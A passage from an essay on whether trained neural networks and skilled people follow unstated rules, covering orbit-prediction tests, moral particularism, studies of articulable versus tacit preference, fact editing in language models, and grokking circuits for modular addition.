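They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems and had a program search for a short formula that matched the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. Two of them were

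$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

For comparison, they gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The search program recovered Newton's law from the method's predictions in all five samples, so the task was possible.

The five formulas show that the fine-tuned network's answers did not follow Newton's law or any other single law that the program could find. This does not mean that the network contained five laws, because a program that has to fit a short formula to bad predictions will produce something strange, and probably something different for each sample.

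Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test that did not depend on force. They made 100 small sets of examples, each based on a different simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each set. If the network organised orbits by these quantities, its copies should give similar answers for similar systems. Instead, the copies often gave different answers for very similar systems, and they also often gave similar answers when the systems were very different.

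Vafa and colleagues applied the same approach to another network, which had learned about the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Its preferred next move was almost always legal. When they fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as those on the correct one. The network seemed to have learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict legal moves.

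They also gave a small test to three language models of the time: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the other 440. Most of the results were poor, although these models could certainly have stated Newton's law. The models were not told that the numbers were forces, so they may not have recognised that the law applied.

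The main limitation of these tests is that they measure what a network learns easily from a few new examples. The network might have used something like Newton's law to predict orbits, but in a form that fine-tuning on force could not readily use. Training also did little to favour that law, because Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every simulated orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's rule was enough to predict it.

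Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more specific problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks on the coordinates themselves, adding a little random noise to make the networks more stable, and varied how many past positions each network could use.

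When a network could use 100 past positions of a planet, a simple formula applied to its activations recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it could use only two, the reverse was true. Newton's method needs only two positions, because together they give the planet's location and velocity, whereas fitting an ellipse requires more of the path. The networks with longer histories predicted better, so choosing by accuracy alone would have favoured the ones that seemed to use Kepler's rule.

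Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving the sun the same mass in every simulation, so their networks never had to learn how the force depends on mass. They also did not change the force values inside a network to see whether its predicted orbit changed, so the network may have contained those values without using them to predict where the planet would go.

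## How much of a skilled judgement can be written as rules

Testing the networks for Newton's law made sense because planets obey a law that fits on one line. It is less obvious that a kind person's decisions or an editor's choice of short stories follow anything similar. Such people may judge well and consistently without having a principle at all.

### Virtue without a rule book

John McDowell defended this view of moral virtue in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell counts this sensitivity as knowledge. He finds it quite implausible that anyone could reduce an adult's moral outlook to general principles, even ones she cannot express, that she applies to the facts of each case to decide what to do. However subtle the rules, whoever wrote them would meet cases in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong to her,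 and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

In one of McDowell's examples, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends and her awareness that this one is upset explain what she did. But on another evening, when she has promised the host a speech, she might rightly go to the party instead. McDowell thinks she sees one fact about each situation as the one that matters, and that no ranking of her concerns made in advance would pick out that fact every time.

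A consistent person treats similar cases alike, but McDowell argues that this does not require a principle that settles which cases are similar. He calls the assumption that it does a prejudice, and answers it with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to continue a number series. Everyone can state the rule "add 2", but stating it does not guarantee that the pupil will write 1002 after 1000. He has to share other people's sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, a moral judgement that depends on it more openly may be just as consistent.

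This is a good reason to think that consistency does not require a formula, but a weaker reason to think that nothing like tacit knowledge is at work. McDowell argues that a psychological mechanism behind the pupil's answers would add nothing to our confidence in his next one, because our only evidence for the mechanism is his past answers. But Syst and List showed that injuries and corrections provide evidence that is missing from a record of right answers. McDowell himself allows that a theory about the pupil's physiology could support predictions about what he will do.

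In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart took a similar view of skills in general. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver responds to the sound and feel of the car. They argued that experts recognise a situation as similar to ones they have met and act accordingly, rather than applying the beginner's rules faster. This may well describe what experts are aware of. But speakers who say "gutches" are not aware of following a rule either, so experts' lack of awareness of rules does not show that they follow none.

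### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell, arguing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that rational moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. His main argument is that a feature can count in favour of something in one case and against it in another. If a thing looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I think a drug has swapped red and blue in my vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, if an act is illegal, that is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest against a bad law.

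A defender of principles can add exceptions, for example by saying that a promise is a reason to do what one promised unless the act is immoral or someone extracted the promise by force. Dancy replies that such a list has no obvious end, and that it confuses reasons with the conditions that allow something to be a reason. The absence of force allows a promise to be a reason, but is not itself a reason to keep the promise.

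Dancy also denies that "That is stealing, so you shouldn't do it" has a hidden premise about stealing in general. He thinks the speaker is pointing out a reason without making any inference. Hitchcock thought that such arguments usually have no missing premise, but that a general licence lay behind them. Dancy's account has no such licence either. He thinks experience teaches us the range of differences that a feature such as cruelty can make. Similarly, a competent speaker knows what "and" contributes to "two and two make four" and to "John and Mary lifted the boulder", although Dancy doubts that the word has a single core meaning.

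Reasons may change from case to case according to rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports this as a standard reply to the argument from changing reasons. In the case of the drug, it is easy to state when looking red is evidence of being blue. English plural endings also vary with the sound before them, and a short rule covers the variation. The same article notes that a person may just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if rules govern grammar. More examples of exceptions cannot show that moral exceptions follow no rule, so particularists need some other reason for that claim.

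### What a finite learner must have picked up

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), argued that there must be a pattern. They start from how our judgements change with new information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and think it right. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we think it wrong again.

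Their argument about learning, as Tsu (2012) sets it out in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, goes roughly like this:

1. People learn to use words such as "right" and "game" from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply the words correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which people have latched onto.
4. So right actions have something in common besides being right, even if it is very complicated.

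Wittgenstein had claimed that games have nothing in common except being games. Suppose one game shares a feature $F_1$ with a second, the second shares $F_2$ with a third, and the third shares $F_3$ with a fourth. No single feature runs through all four. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that every game $x$ still satisfies

$$F_1(x) \lor F_2(x) \lor F_3(x).$$

The features $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ might help us classify a fifth game. The formula may still look like a trick, because the four games also share the property of being one of those four, but that property is no help with a fifth. The right features are hard to find. If they included competition and skill, for example, the formula would count wars and surgical operations as games.

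The philosopher Jay Garfield objected that if the pattern is simple enough for people to learn, it is odd that nobody has stated it, and if it is enormously complex, it is hard to see how they learn it. Tsu agrees that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people grasp something so complicated. The objection seems weaker now than it did in 2000. Children learn grammars that linguists are still trying to write down, and neural networks learn regularities that no programmer could have specified.

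McDowell had answered this argument before it was made. A teacher gives a pupil a few examples, says something about why each is right, and the pupil goes on to new cases. He agreed that this is remarkable, but thought it would be no less remarkable if the pupil had to guess a universal formula from the same examples. He preferred to say that the teaching changes the pupil's sense of which situations are alike.

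The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that verdicts based on a sense of likeness must follow some pattern, even if a very long one, because the person making them has a finite brain. But their argument does not show that anything in the person corresponds to the whole pattern. Someone who compares each new case with cases she remembers may reach verdicts that fit a general principle without having a single state that produces them all.

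Researchers can try to measure how much of such a pattern anyone could write down. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that we can't fully capture evaluative words in other terms, for general reasons that have nothing to do with their being evaluative. If so, ethics is not a special case, and the same difficulty should appear with much more technical judgements.

### Predicting what people will choose

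Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied how much of a skilled judgement can be written as rules across seven fields: mathematics, software, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts and turned them into 42 prediction tasks. The judgements came from decisions people had already made, such as whether a journal or conference accepted a paper, which articles a newspaper put on its homepage, and how many votes a joke received online.

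For each task they compared three predictors.

| Predictor | What it uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Checks that a computer can carry out | How many failing tests a change to some code repairs |
| Programs and written criteria | The same checks, plus a language model's scores for criteria stated in words | "Every inference warranted, no jumps" in a proof; a story's rhythm when read aloud |
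| Full model | The text itself, usually with the scores as well | None stated: the model learns from the texts and the judgements |

The *articulability gap* is the difference between the second predictor and the full model. It measures how much better a model can predict people's choices by learning directly from those choices than by using written criteria.

Spangher and colleagues scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. If $A$ is the score with programs and written criteria, and $T$ is the full model's score, the articulable share of the preference is

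$$\frac{A - 0.5}{T - 0.5}.$$

For votes on stories in an online writing forum, $A$ was 0.665 and $T$ was 0.792, so the share was $0.165 / 0.292$, or about 57%. This is a share of what the full model can predict, and the model may miss much of what influences the voters.

A gap might just mean that nobody had thought of the right criteria. Spangher and colleagues searched for criteria with four automatic methods, including showing a language model successful and unsuccessful texts and asking what distinguished them. They then estimated the value of the criteria they had missed, with a technique biologists use to estimate how many species remain undiscovered. If the latest sample contains many new species, there are probably many more to find.

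Let $G$ be the improvement in the score from the last round of searching, and $\mu$ the proportion of that round's proposals that were new. The estimated limit on what undiscovered criteria could add is

$$\frac{G\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

This is the total that further rounds would add if each added $\mu$ times as much as the one before. For example, if the last round raised the score by 0.004 and one proposal in five was new, all the missing criteria together would add at most 0.001. On the story task, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the projected limit was 0.668.

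The estimate assumes that the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested this by cutting seven searches short at 30 points, and the later gains always stayed within the limit. But the estimate would miss an important criterion that none of the four methods can propose.

The full model could also do well by using features unrelated to quality. For example, stories posted at a busy time of day may get more votes without being any better. Spangher and colleagues searched for such features and corrected for them, which lowered the full model's score on the story task from 0.79 towards 0.73. They put the gap on this task at 34 to 43%. By the formula above, the gap would be only about 28% if the full model's score fell all the way to 0.73 and the other score stayed at 0.665.

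### Where written criteria fall short

In software, mathematics, journalism and law, written criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the preference that the full model could predict. In fiction, academic peer review and humour, they captured 61 to 85%. The gap between them and the full model was larger on some individual tasks, reaching 26% in mathematics and 28% in software.

Spangher and colleagues group humour with the least articulable fields but also call it highly articulable. It seems to belong at the top of the lower range. Written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on jokes, whereas fiction and peer review had gaps of 34 to 39%. For jokes, programs accounted for only about a third of what the written criteria captured.

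Programs alone did badly on some tasks that seem well suited to them. On a mathematics forum, automatic checks of correctness hardly predicted which answer the questioner would accept, scoring at most 0.55. Criteria such as brevity and clarity scored about 0.65.

The gaps also depended on who was judging. Written criteria left no gap for lists of the best fiction, which editors or judges choose, but missed 43% of the predictable preference in readers' votes on stories. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of *collective tacit knowledge*, which belongs to a group whose norms shift too often for anyone to write them down.

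A less interesting explanation is that different judges follow different rules. Suppose half the readers of a forum vote for surprising endings and the other half for plain prose. Each reader could state her own rule, but the vote totals would follow a pattern that no reader had in mind. Spangher and colleagues had separate ratings from individual judges only for peer review, so in most fields they could not tell a shared but unstated standard from a mixture of different ones.

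They say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. Their case rests on testing other explanations. The gap remained when they worded the criteria better, used stronger language models to apply them, and combined the scores more flexibly. Using separate criteria for different subfields did not help much either. But no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced editor might have supplied some that the automatic search missed.

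The judgements are also imperfect evidence of quality. Citations partly measure attention, and a programmer may reject good code because it does not suit the project's plans. If the full model learns to predict attention or fit with a project's plans, the gap widens for reasons unrelated to taste.

Some of the gap between the full model and the written criteria may also come from missing information, rather than from a limit on what words can express. Two people examined texts that scored highly with the full model but not with the written criteria, and often found them clear, surprising or new. "Prefer papers with a new idea" is easy to write down, but a language model reading one paper may lack information about what others in the field have published, whereas the full model has learned from thousands of papers.

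The measurement can also overstate how much of the judgement the criteria capture. One of the strongest criteria for jokes was how likely people were to share them. A language model that can apply this criterion must already have a good sense of what people find funny, and the criterion does not explain that sense. McDowell made a similar point about teaching virtue, where any list of examples ends with an "and so on" that relies on the hearer having caught on. Polanyi likewise said that explicit knowledge rests on a tacit grasp of how to apply it. So the 85% for jokes is the share that the criteria capture when a reader who already understands jokes applies them, and a reader without that understanding would get much less from them.

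### Writing down what tutors do

Some experts may leave their criteria unwritten only because they are bad at explaining them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked whether a language model could explain the criteria for them. They used extracts from real online mathematics lessons for children in the first five years of school. Each extract ended with a child's mistake, and was followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given.

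Other researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their account into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the extracts to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to infer the experts' thinking process. It produced a longer guide, one version of which had eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort and asking probing questions. For comparison, they also had it write some guides without seeing any lessons and others limited to three steps.

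In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to mistakes in 122 new extracts. In the second, 456 people who had never taught mathematics read one guide or none, then replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for qualities such as usefulness and care. Its overall scores agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors (a correlation of 0.71).

| Guide | Gain in GPT-4o's score over using no guide | Experts' lead over novices given the guide |
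|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written without seeing lessons | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Written from lessons, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Written from lessons, any length | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guide written from lessons did best in both experiments, and novices who read it scored about as well as the experts. Cho and colleagues conclude that the guide captured tacit knowledge the experts had struggled to express.

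The guide was useful, but there are several reasons to doubt that the experts had been following the rules in it. In the first experiment, general advice on correcting students from a college website, which nobody had derived from these tutors, produced overall scores about as high, although the replies were less useful and more caring. In the second experiment, the guide's main advantage over the interview steps was that it produced more caring replies. Around 60% of the novices who read the guide began their replies with something like "Great job" or "Good try", which is easy to learn from an instruction to acknowledge the child's effort.

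GPT-4o also scored 0.68 points higher with the guide than the experts did with their own replies. If the experts had been following the guide, GPT-4o would probably have scored about the same as they did, since it would have been copying their method. When a child thought that four cookies minus three left ten, one expert replied "Great try!" and suggested drawing the cookies and erasing three. That reply fits some of the guide's eight steps, but it would fit many other guides too.

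A model can score better than a person while using the same method, because it may apply the method more consistently. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that simple formulas fitted to clinicians' diagnoses were often more accurate than the clinicians, partly because the formulas gave the same answer to the same evidence every time. But a formula can predict a clinician's diagnoses without describing how she reaches them. Many different rules fit the same judgements, and a language model that looks for a rule afterwards will tend to choose one that is easy to state.

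The comparison with the interviews is also somewhat unfair to the experts. Their three steps came with long lists of options, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question, but no guidance on when to use each one. The guide from the lessons gave readers instructions. It may therefore have succeeded because instructions help novices more than a classification does, rather than because the experts knew more than they could tell.

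To find out whether a tutor uses one of the eight steps, a researcher would have to change something about the tutor. Suppose an expert tutor who always praises a child's effort becomes convinced, during lessons on fractions, that praising wrong answers makes children careless. If she also stops praising wrong answers in geometry, without anyone mentioning geometry, a single state probably caused the praise in both subjects. If she still says "good try" to wrong answers in geometry, the written step may only have summarised several separate habits.

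## Looking for unstated rules inside a trained network

The common cause test is much easier to run on neural networks than on people. A researcher can do something very similar to switching off a habit in a network and see what else changes, which nobody can do with a tutor's habit of praising effort. Martin Davies, who helped devise the test, nevertheless doubted that networks of the usual kind could pass it.

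### Davies's three conditions

Davies gave his reasons in a 1990 article about "connectionist" networks, a common name for neural networks at the time. He set three conditions for tacit knowledge. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding illustrates them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

1. *Semantic description:* the network's inputs and outputs must mean something. Here the inputs are about the Eiffel Tower or the Brandenburg Gate, and the outputs name cities.
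2. *Causal systematicity:* where several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern of meaning, one mechanism must help to produce all of them. Every sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower, however worded, must lead to "Paris" through the same part of the network.
3. *Syntactic structure:* inputs with a common meaning must also have a physical property in common that engages this mechanism. For example, one unit might be active whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up. (Davies's use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.)

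The second condition is the common cause test, but Davies's doubts came from the third. In a conventional computer program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it appears. In a neural network, the activations for a word depend on the words around it, so the pattern for "coffee" is somewhat different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no property in common, nothing can direct them all to one mechanism, and the network fails the second condition too.

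Budding replies that the third condition is too strict for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer starts by turning each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training gives words with similar meanings similar embeddings. Budding argues that inputs don't need to share an identical property, as long as their embeddings are close enough for later layers to process them in the same way.

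Similar embeddings for similar sentences make a common mechanism possible but do not guarantee one, because the network could still have a separate mechanism for each sentence. Budding recognises that nobody has confirmed that similar inputs take identical routes, and relies on indirect evidence from interventions. Interventions seem to be the right evidence to use. If one reveals a single mechanism behind all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, those sentences must have something in common that leads to it, even if nobody can say what.

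### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main evidence comes from experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) changed facts stored in a language model. They worked roughly as follows:

1. They gave the model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its activations until it stopped answering "Paris".
2. They restored the original activations bit by bit to find out which ones brought the right answer back. Certain parts of the middle layers turned out to matter most.
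3. They treated these parts as a store that matches a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, with its properties. They then calculated a change to the weights that would match the tower with Rome.
4. They tested the altered model on reworded sentences about the tower and on sentences about other things.

Most of the answers about the tower changed together, and most of the others stayed the same. Davies would expect this pattern from a common cause, and it resembles what happens to Syst's other strings when a teacher corrects BAG to "vag". The effects also went beyond rewordings of the edited fact. According to Budding, after an edit that made the model place the tower in Berlin, it wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

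However, a single state behind every answer about the Eiffel Tower is tacit knowledge of only one fact. A model could have such a state for every landmark and still be like List with respect to any more general rule. Nothing in these experiments corresponds to the ability of Berko's adults to form the plural of a word they had never heard.

There is also some doubt about what the edits changed. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well as editing the part where the second step had located the fact. A successful edit therefore shows that certain weights can affect all the answers about the tower, but not that those weights stored the fact beforehand.

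Budding suggests that several layers may jointly store a single fact. If so, the sentences about the tower could still have a common cause, but one more spread out than Meng and colleagues supposed. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and repeated this later in 2025 in a doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, which sets criteria for interventions that can identify common causes. It would be more convincing to remove something already in the network after predicting exactly which answers should get worse.

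### Adding on a circle

Researchers have looked for unstated rules most thoroughly in networks trained on modular addition, where the count returns to zero on reaching a certain number. On a clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with the count returning to zero at 113. They trained it on 30% of the $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs.

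The network soon got all its training sums right but almost all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others began to rise, reaching nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds $a$ and $b$.

It treats each number as an angle, so that counting upwards means going round a circle. It uses five circles, which differ in how far each step goes. On circle $k$, one step is the angle

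$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}, \qquad k = 14,\ 35,\ 41,\ 42,\ 52.$$

1. For each circle, the network finds the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. These are the coordinates of two points on the circle.
2. It multiplies and combines them to get the sine and cosine of the two angles added together. For the cosine, it uses a rule from school trigonometry, in which $x$ stands here for the first angle, $w_k a$, and $y$ for the second, $w_k b$:

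$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y.$$

3. It compares the result with every possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112, and adds up the scores from the five circles:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The number $\alpha_k$ is how much circle $k$ counts. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is zero or a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest possible score on every circle. A wrong answer may do almost as well on one circle, but it will do worse on others. Take 100 + 20, which is 7 in this arithmetic. If all the circles count equally, the scores for 7 and for the wrong answer 15 are:

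| Possible answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they removed any one of the five circles' contributions from its output, its predictions became much worse. Removing the 51 other circles that the network could have used did no harm. Keeping only the five circles' contributions reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, and the network's accuracy did not change.

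This is the clearest case of one shared rule. Each circle contributes to all 12,769 sums, just as Syst's state for B contributes to all 25 strings that begin with B. The network also cannot state the rule, because it can only output numbers.

The network's answers perfectly fit the rule most people would use, which is to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is too large. But the interventions support a different description of how the network gets those answers. Its behaviour alone could not have shown which method it uses. A researcher can check every possible sum, which rules out anything like Kripke's quus, but a table of 12,769 memorised answers would pass the same check.

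The network did begin by memorising. From about the 1,400th pass to the 9,400th, it still did badly on sums it had not seen, as if it had only memorised its examples, but the circles that made up its general method were already forming. Nanda and colleagues found this by removing the five circles' contributions at different points in training and measuring how much worse the network did on the *training* sums. Memorised answers should mostly survive this, but the harm grew steadily. The network shed what it had memorised only after that, partly because the training penalised large weights and the circles needed smaller ones.

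### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks learn different methods for the same sums. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues gave the name Clock to the method above and described another, the Pizza. A Clock network multiplies coordinates to get the sum of two angles. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that a Pizza network adds the coordinates of the two points. This gives the direction halfway between them, and the network can work out the answer from that direction.

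Halfway points are less reliable. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 6 and 12. Yet 3 + 9 comes to 12, and 6 + 12 comes to 6. A circle therefore says little about two numbers that lie almost opposite each other on it, and the network has to rely on its other circles. For numbers that start again at $p$, a Pizza circle's score for the answer $c$ is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are:

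$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

The Clock and Pizza methods are easy to confuse. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock formula accounts for 81% of the variation in scores made up to follow the Pizza method, and the Pizza formula does equally well on made-up Clock scores. A researcher who tried only one formula might therefore settle on the wrong method. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula improved the fit by 19 percentage points for the made-up Pizza scores but by at most 0.12 points for the networks the paper studied, so those networks were almost certainly not using the Pizza method.

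Small differences in training can lead to different methods. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) cites the finding that a network's settings and random starting weights can affect whether it learns the Clock or the Pizza. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the starting weights also determine which circles a network uses. These networks are a real example of what Quine imagined with his Danish schoolboys, who sounded alike although they had learned different grammars.

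Whether a Clock and a Pizza follow the same rule depends on how much detail the rule includes. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) mentions work from 2025 that treats all the known methods as rough versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 14 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5, so if the remainders are 2 and 4, the number must be 14. Each circle similarly narrows down the possible answers, and together they leave only one. At this level the Clock and the Pizza share a rule, but predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong requires knowing which of the two it used.

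Evidence of the trigonometric method also extends to networks that output images instead of numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a network that takes two images representing numbers and generates an image representing their sum. It found the products of sines and cosines that the method requires.

### Arithmetic in language models

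According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, a language model learns to do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules of thumb rather than a single method. One neuron, for instance, makes the model more likely to answer "5", "05" or "005". Nikankin and colleagues classify it as serving two rules of thumb, one for the pattern 005 and one for answers between 4 and 6.

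A model that relied entirely on such neurons would be much more like List than Syst. Disabling one of them should affect only a small group of answers. The model would still differ from List, because each rule of thumb covers more than one sum and several may contribute to the same answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, falls between the two in how it adds two-digit numbers. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe what happens when it adds 36 and 59. One pathway uses stored associations to estimate that the answer is somewhere near 92. Another looks only at the final digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. (This is not how Claude explains its own addition.)

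If one internal state handles "6 and 9 end in 5", it should help with every sum in which the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. That is $9 \times 9 = 81$ of the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. Such a network is like the reader in Davies's example who had a state for each combination of first and second letters, because each state covers many cases but none covers them all.

A shortcut that would fail by itself may be part of a procedure that works because other parts make up for its imprecision. The rough estimate therefore doesn't show that Claude lacks a reliable method. Queloz and Beckmann use the term *heuristic exclusion fallacy* for the mistake of thinking it does.

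Other evidence points to a more general rule. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. It uses circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, which suit ordinary decimal arithmetic. The researchers had expected a circle with 12 positions for months and one with 7 for weekdays.

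If this is right, damaging those 28 neurons should spoil answers about months and weekdays as well as ordinary sums. That would be good evidence of one shared rule, since nothing about the word "June" suggests ordinary addition. A shared rule would not contradict the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described in Llama-3, a closely related model, because a model can have both a general method and many narrow ones.

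### When a model has several methods

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz argue that such mixtures are typical. In their view, a language model grasps a principle when it stops relying on memorised facts and develops a compact mechanism that connects them. But the simpler mechanisms remain, and the model may use very different kinds of mechanisms side by side.

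The common cause test can miss a state that has a backup. Suppose Syst had two states for the letter B, either one enough to read it. Damaging one would change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant. Something like this happens in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It can complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When researchers suppress one of the parts that copy the name, parts in later layers take over.

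Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task with all the others switched off. They then repeated the search, discouraging it from choosing the same connections. In twenty searches, they found several sets with little overlap. Queloz and Beckmann use this result to warn against the *localisation fallacy*, which is to find one reliable mechanism for a task, see that it is inactive in some cases, and infer that the model has no reliable mechanism in those cases. The inference assumes that the model has only one reliable mechanism for the task, which may be false.

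The warning is sound, but the searches are weaker evidence about what GPT-2 normally does, because a set of connections that can do the job when everything else is switched off may contribute very little when the rest of the network is working. To find out, a researcher would have to disable several sets at once, or correct the model about a few examples and see how far the correction spread.

A model can also contain a reliable rule that fails to control its answer. Two studies cited by Queloz and Beckmann found that language models have a mechanism that evaluates syllogisms by their logical form. But other mechanisms respond to the statements' plausibility and can outweigh it. The models are less likely to accept the argument "all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, therefore some apples are institutions" than a valid argument about apples and fruit.

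Rai and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a simpler task, closing the right number of brackets. In some cases, models failed almost every time because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. These models had a rule, but their answers didn't conform to it. A researcher who looked only at the answers would have missed the rule, just as they would have missed the circles in the modular addition network halfway through training.

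Queloz and Beckmann also discuss a network that learned to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues concluded from its illegal turns that it had not recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) then found an accurate map in its activations. The network made mistakes on unusual journeys because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on the map. Some of the failures in the experiments on planetary orbits may have had a similar cause, but nobody has shown this.

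### What one neuron does

Researchers can damage one rule at a time more easily if each neuron is involved in only one concept. They have usually thought that most neurons in a language model are involved in several. A model seems to need far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents them with overlapping groups of neurons. Switching off one neuron would then disturb several unrelated concepts, and a researcher could mistake those disturbances for signs of a common rule. Researchers therefore often train a second network to sort a model's activity into more meaningful units.

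Most neurons in the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied had a single job. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula based on a single circle accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity. But 44 neurons shared the circle with $k = 14$, and the rule for addition required all five circles, so each neuron with a single job had only a small part of the rule.

A neuron's single job can also be as narrow as raising the probability of answers between 4 and 6. Finding neurons with a single job therefore doesn't show whether the network uses a shared rule or something closer to a list. Such neurons mainly make the common cause test easier to interpret, because switching one off should have fewer side effects.

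### Reading a rule into the network

Someone might object that these researchers find the rules they already expect to find. Mathematicians who know about waves look for waves, and they can always find some, because any table of numbers can be written as a sum of waves. The waves they find might play no part in how the network works. This is a more serious problem than Wright's complaint that a list of sentence meanings and some facts about the brain would do as well as a theory with rules.

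The objection is strong against studies that only decode information. Researchers often train a separate program to read some feature, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's activations. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might make that possible, but nobody would say the pond represents the word.

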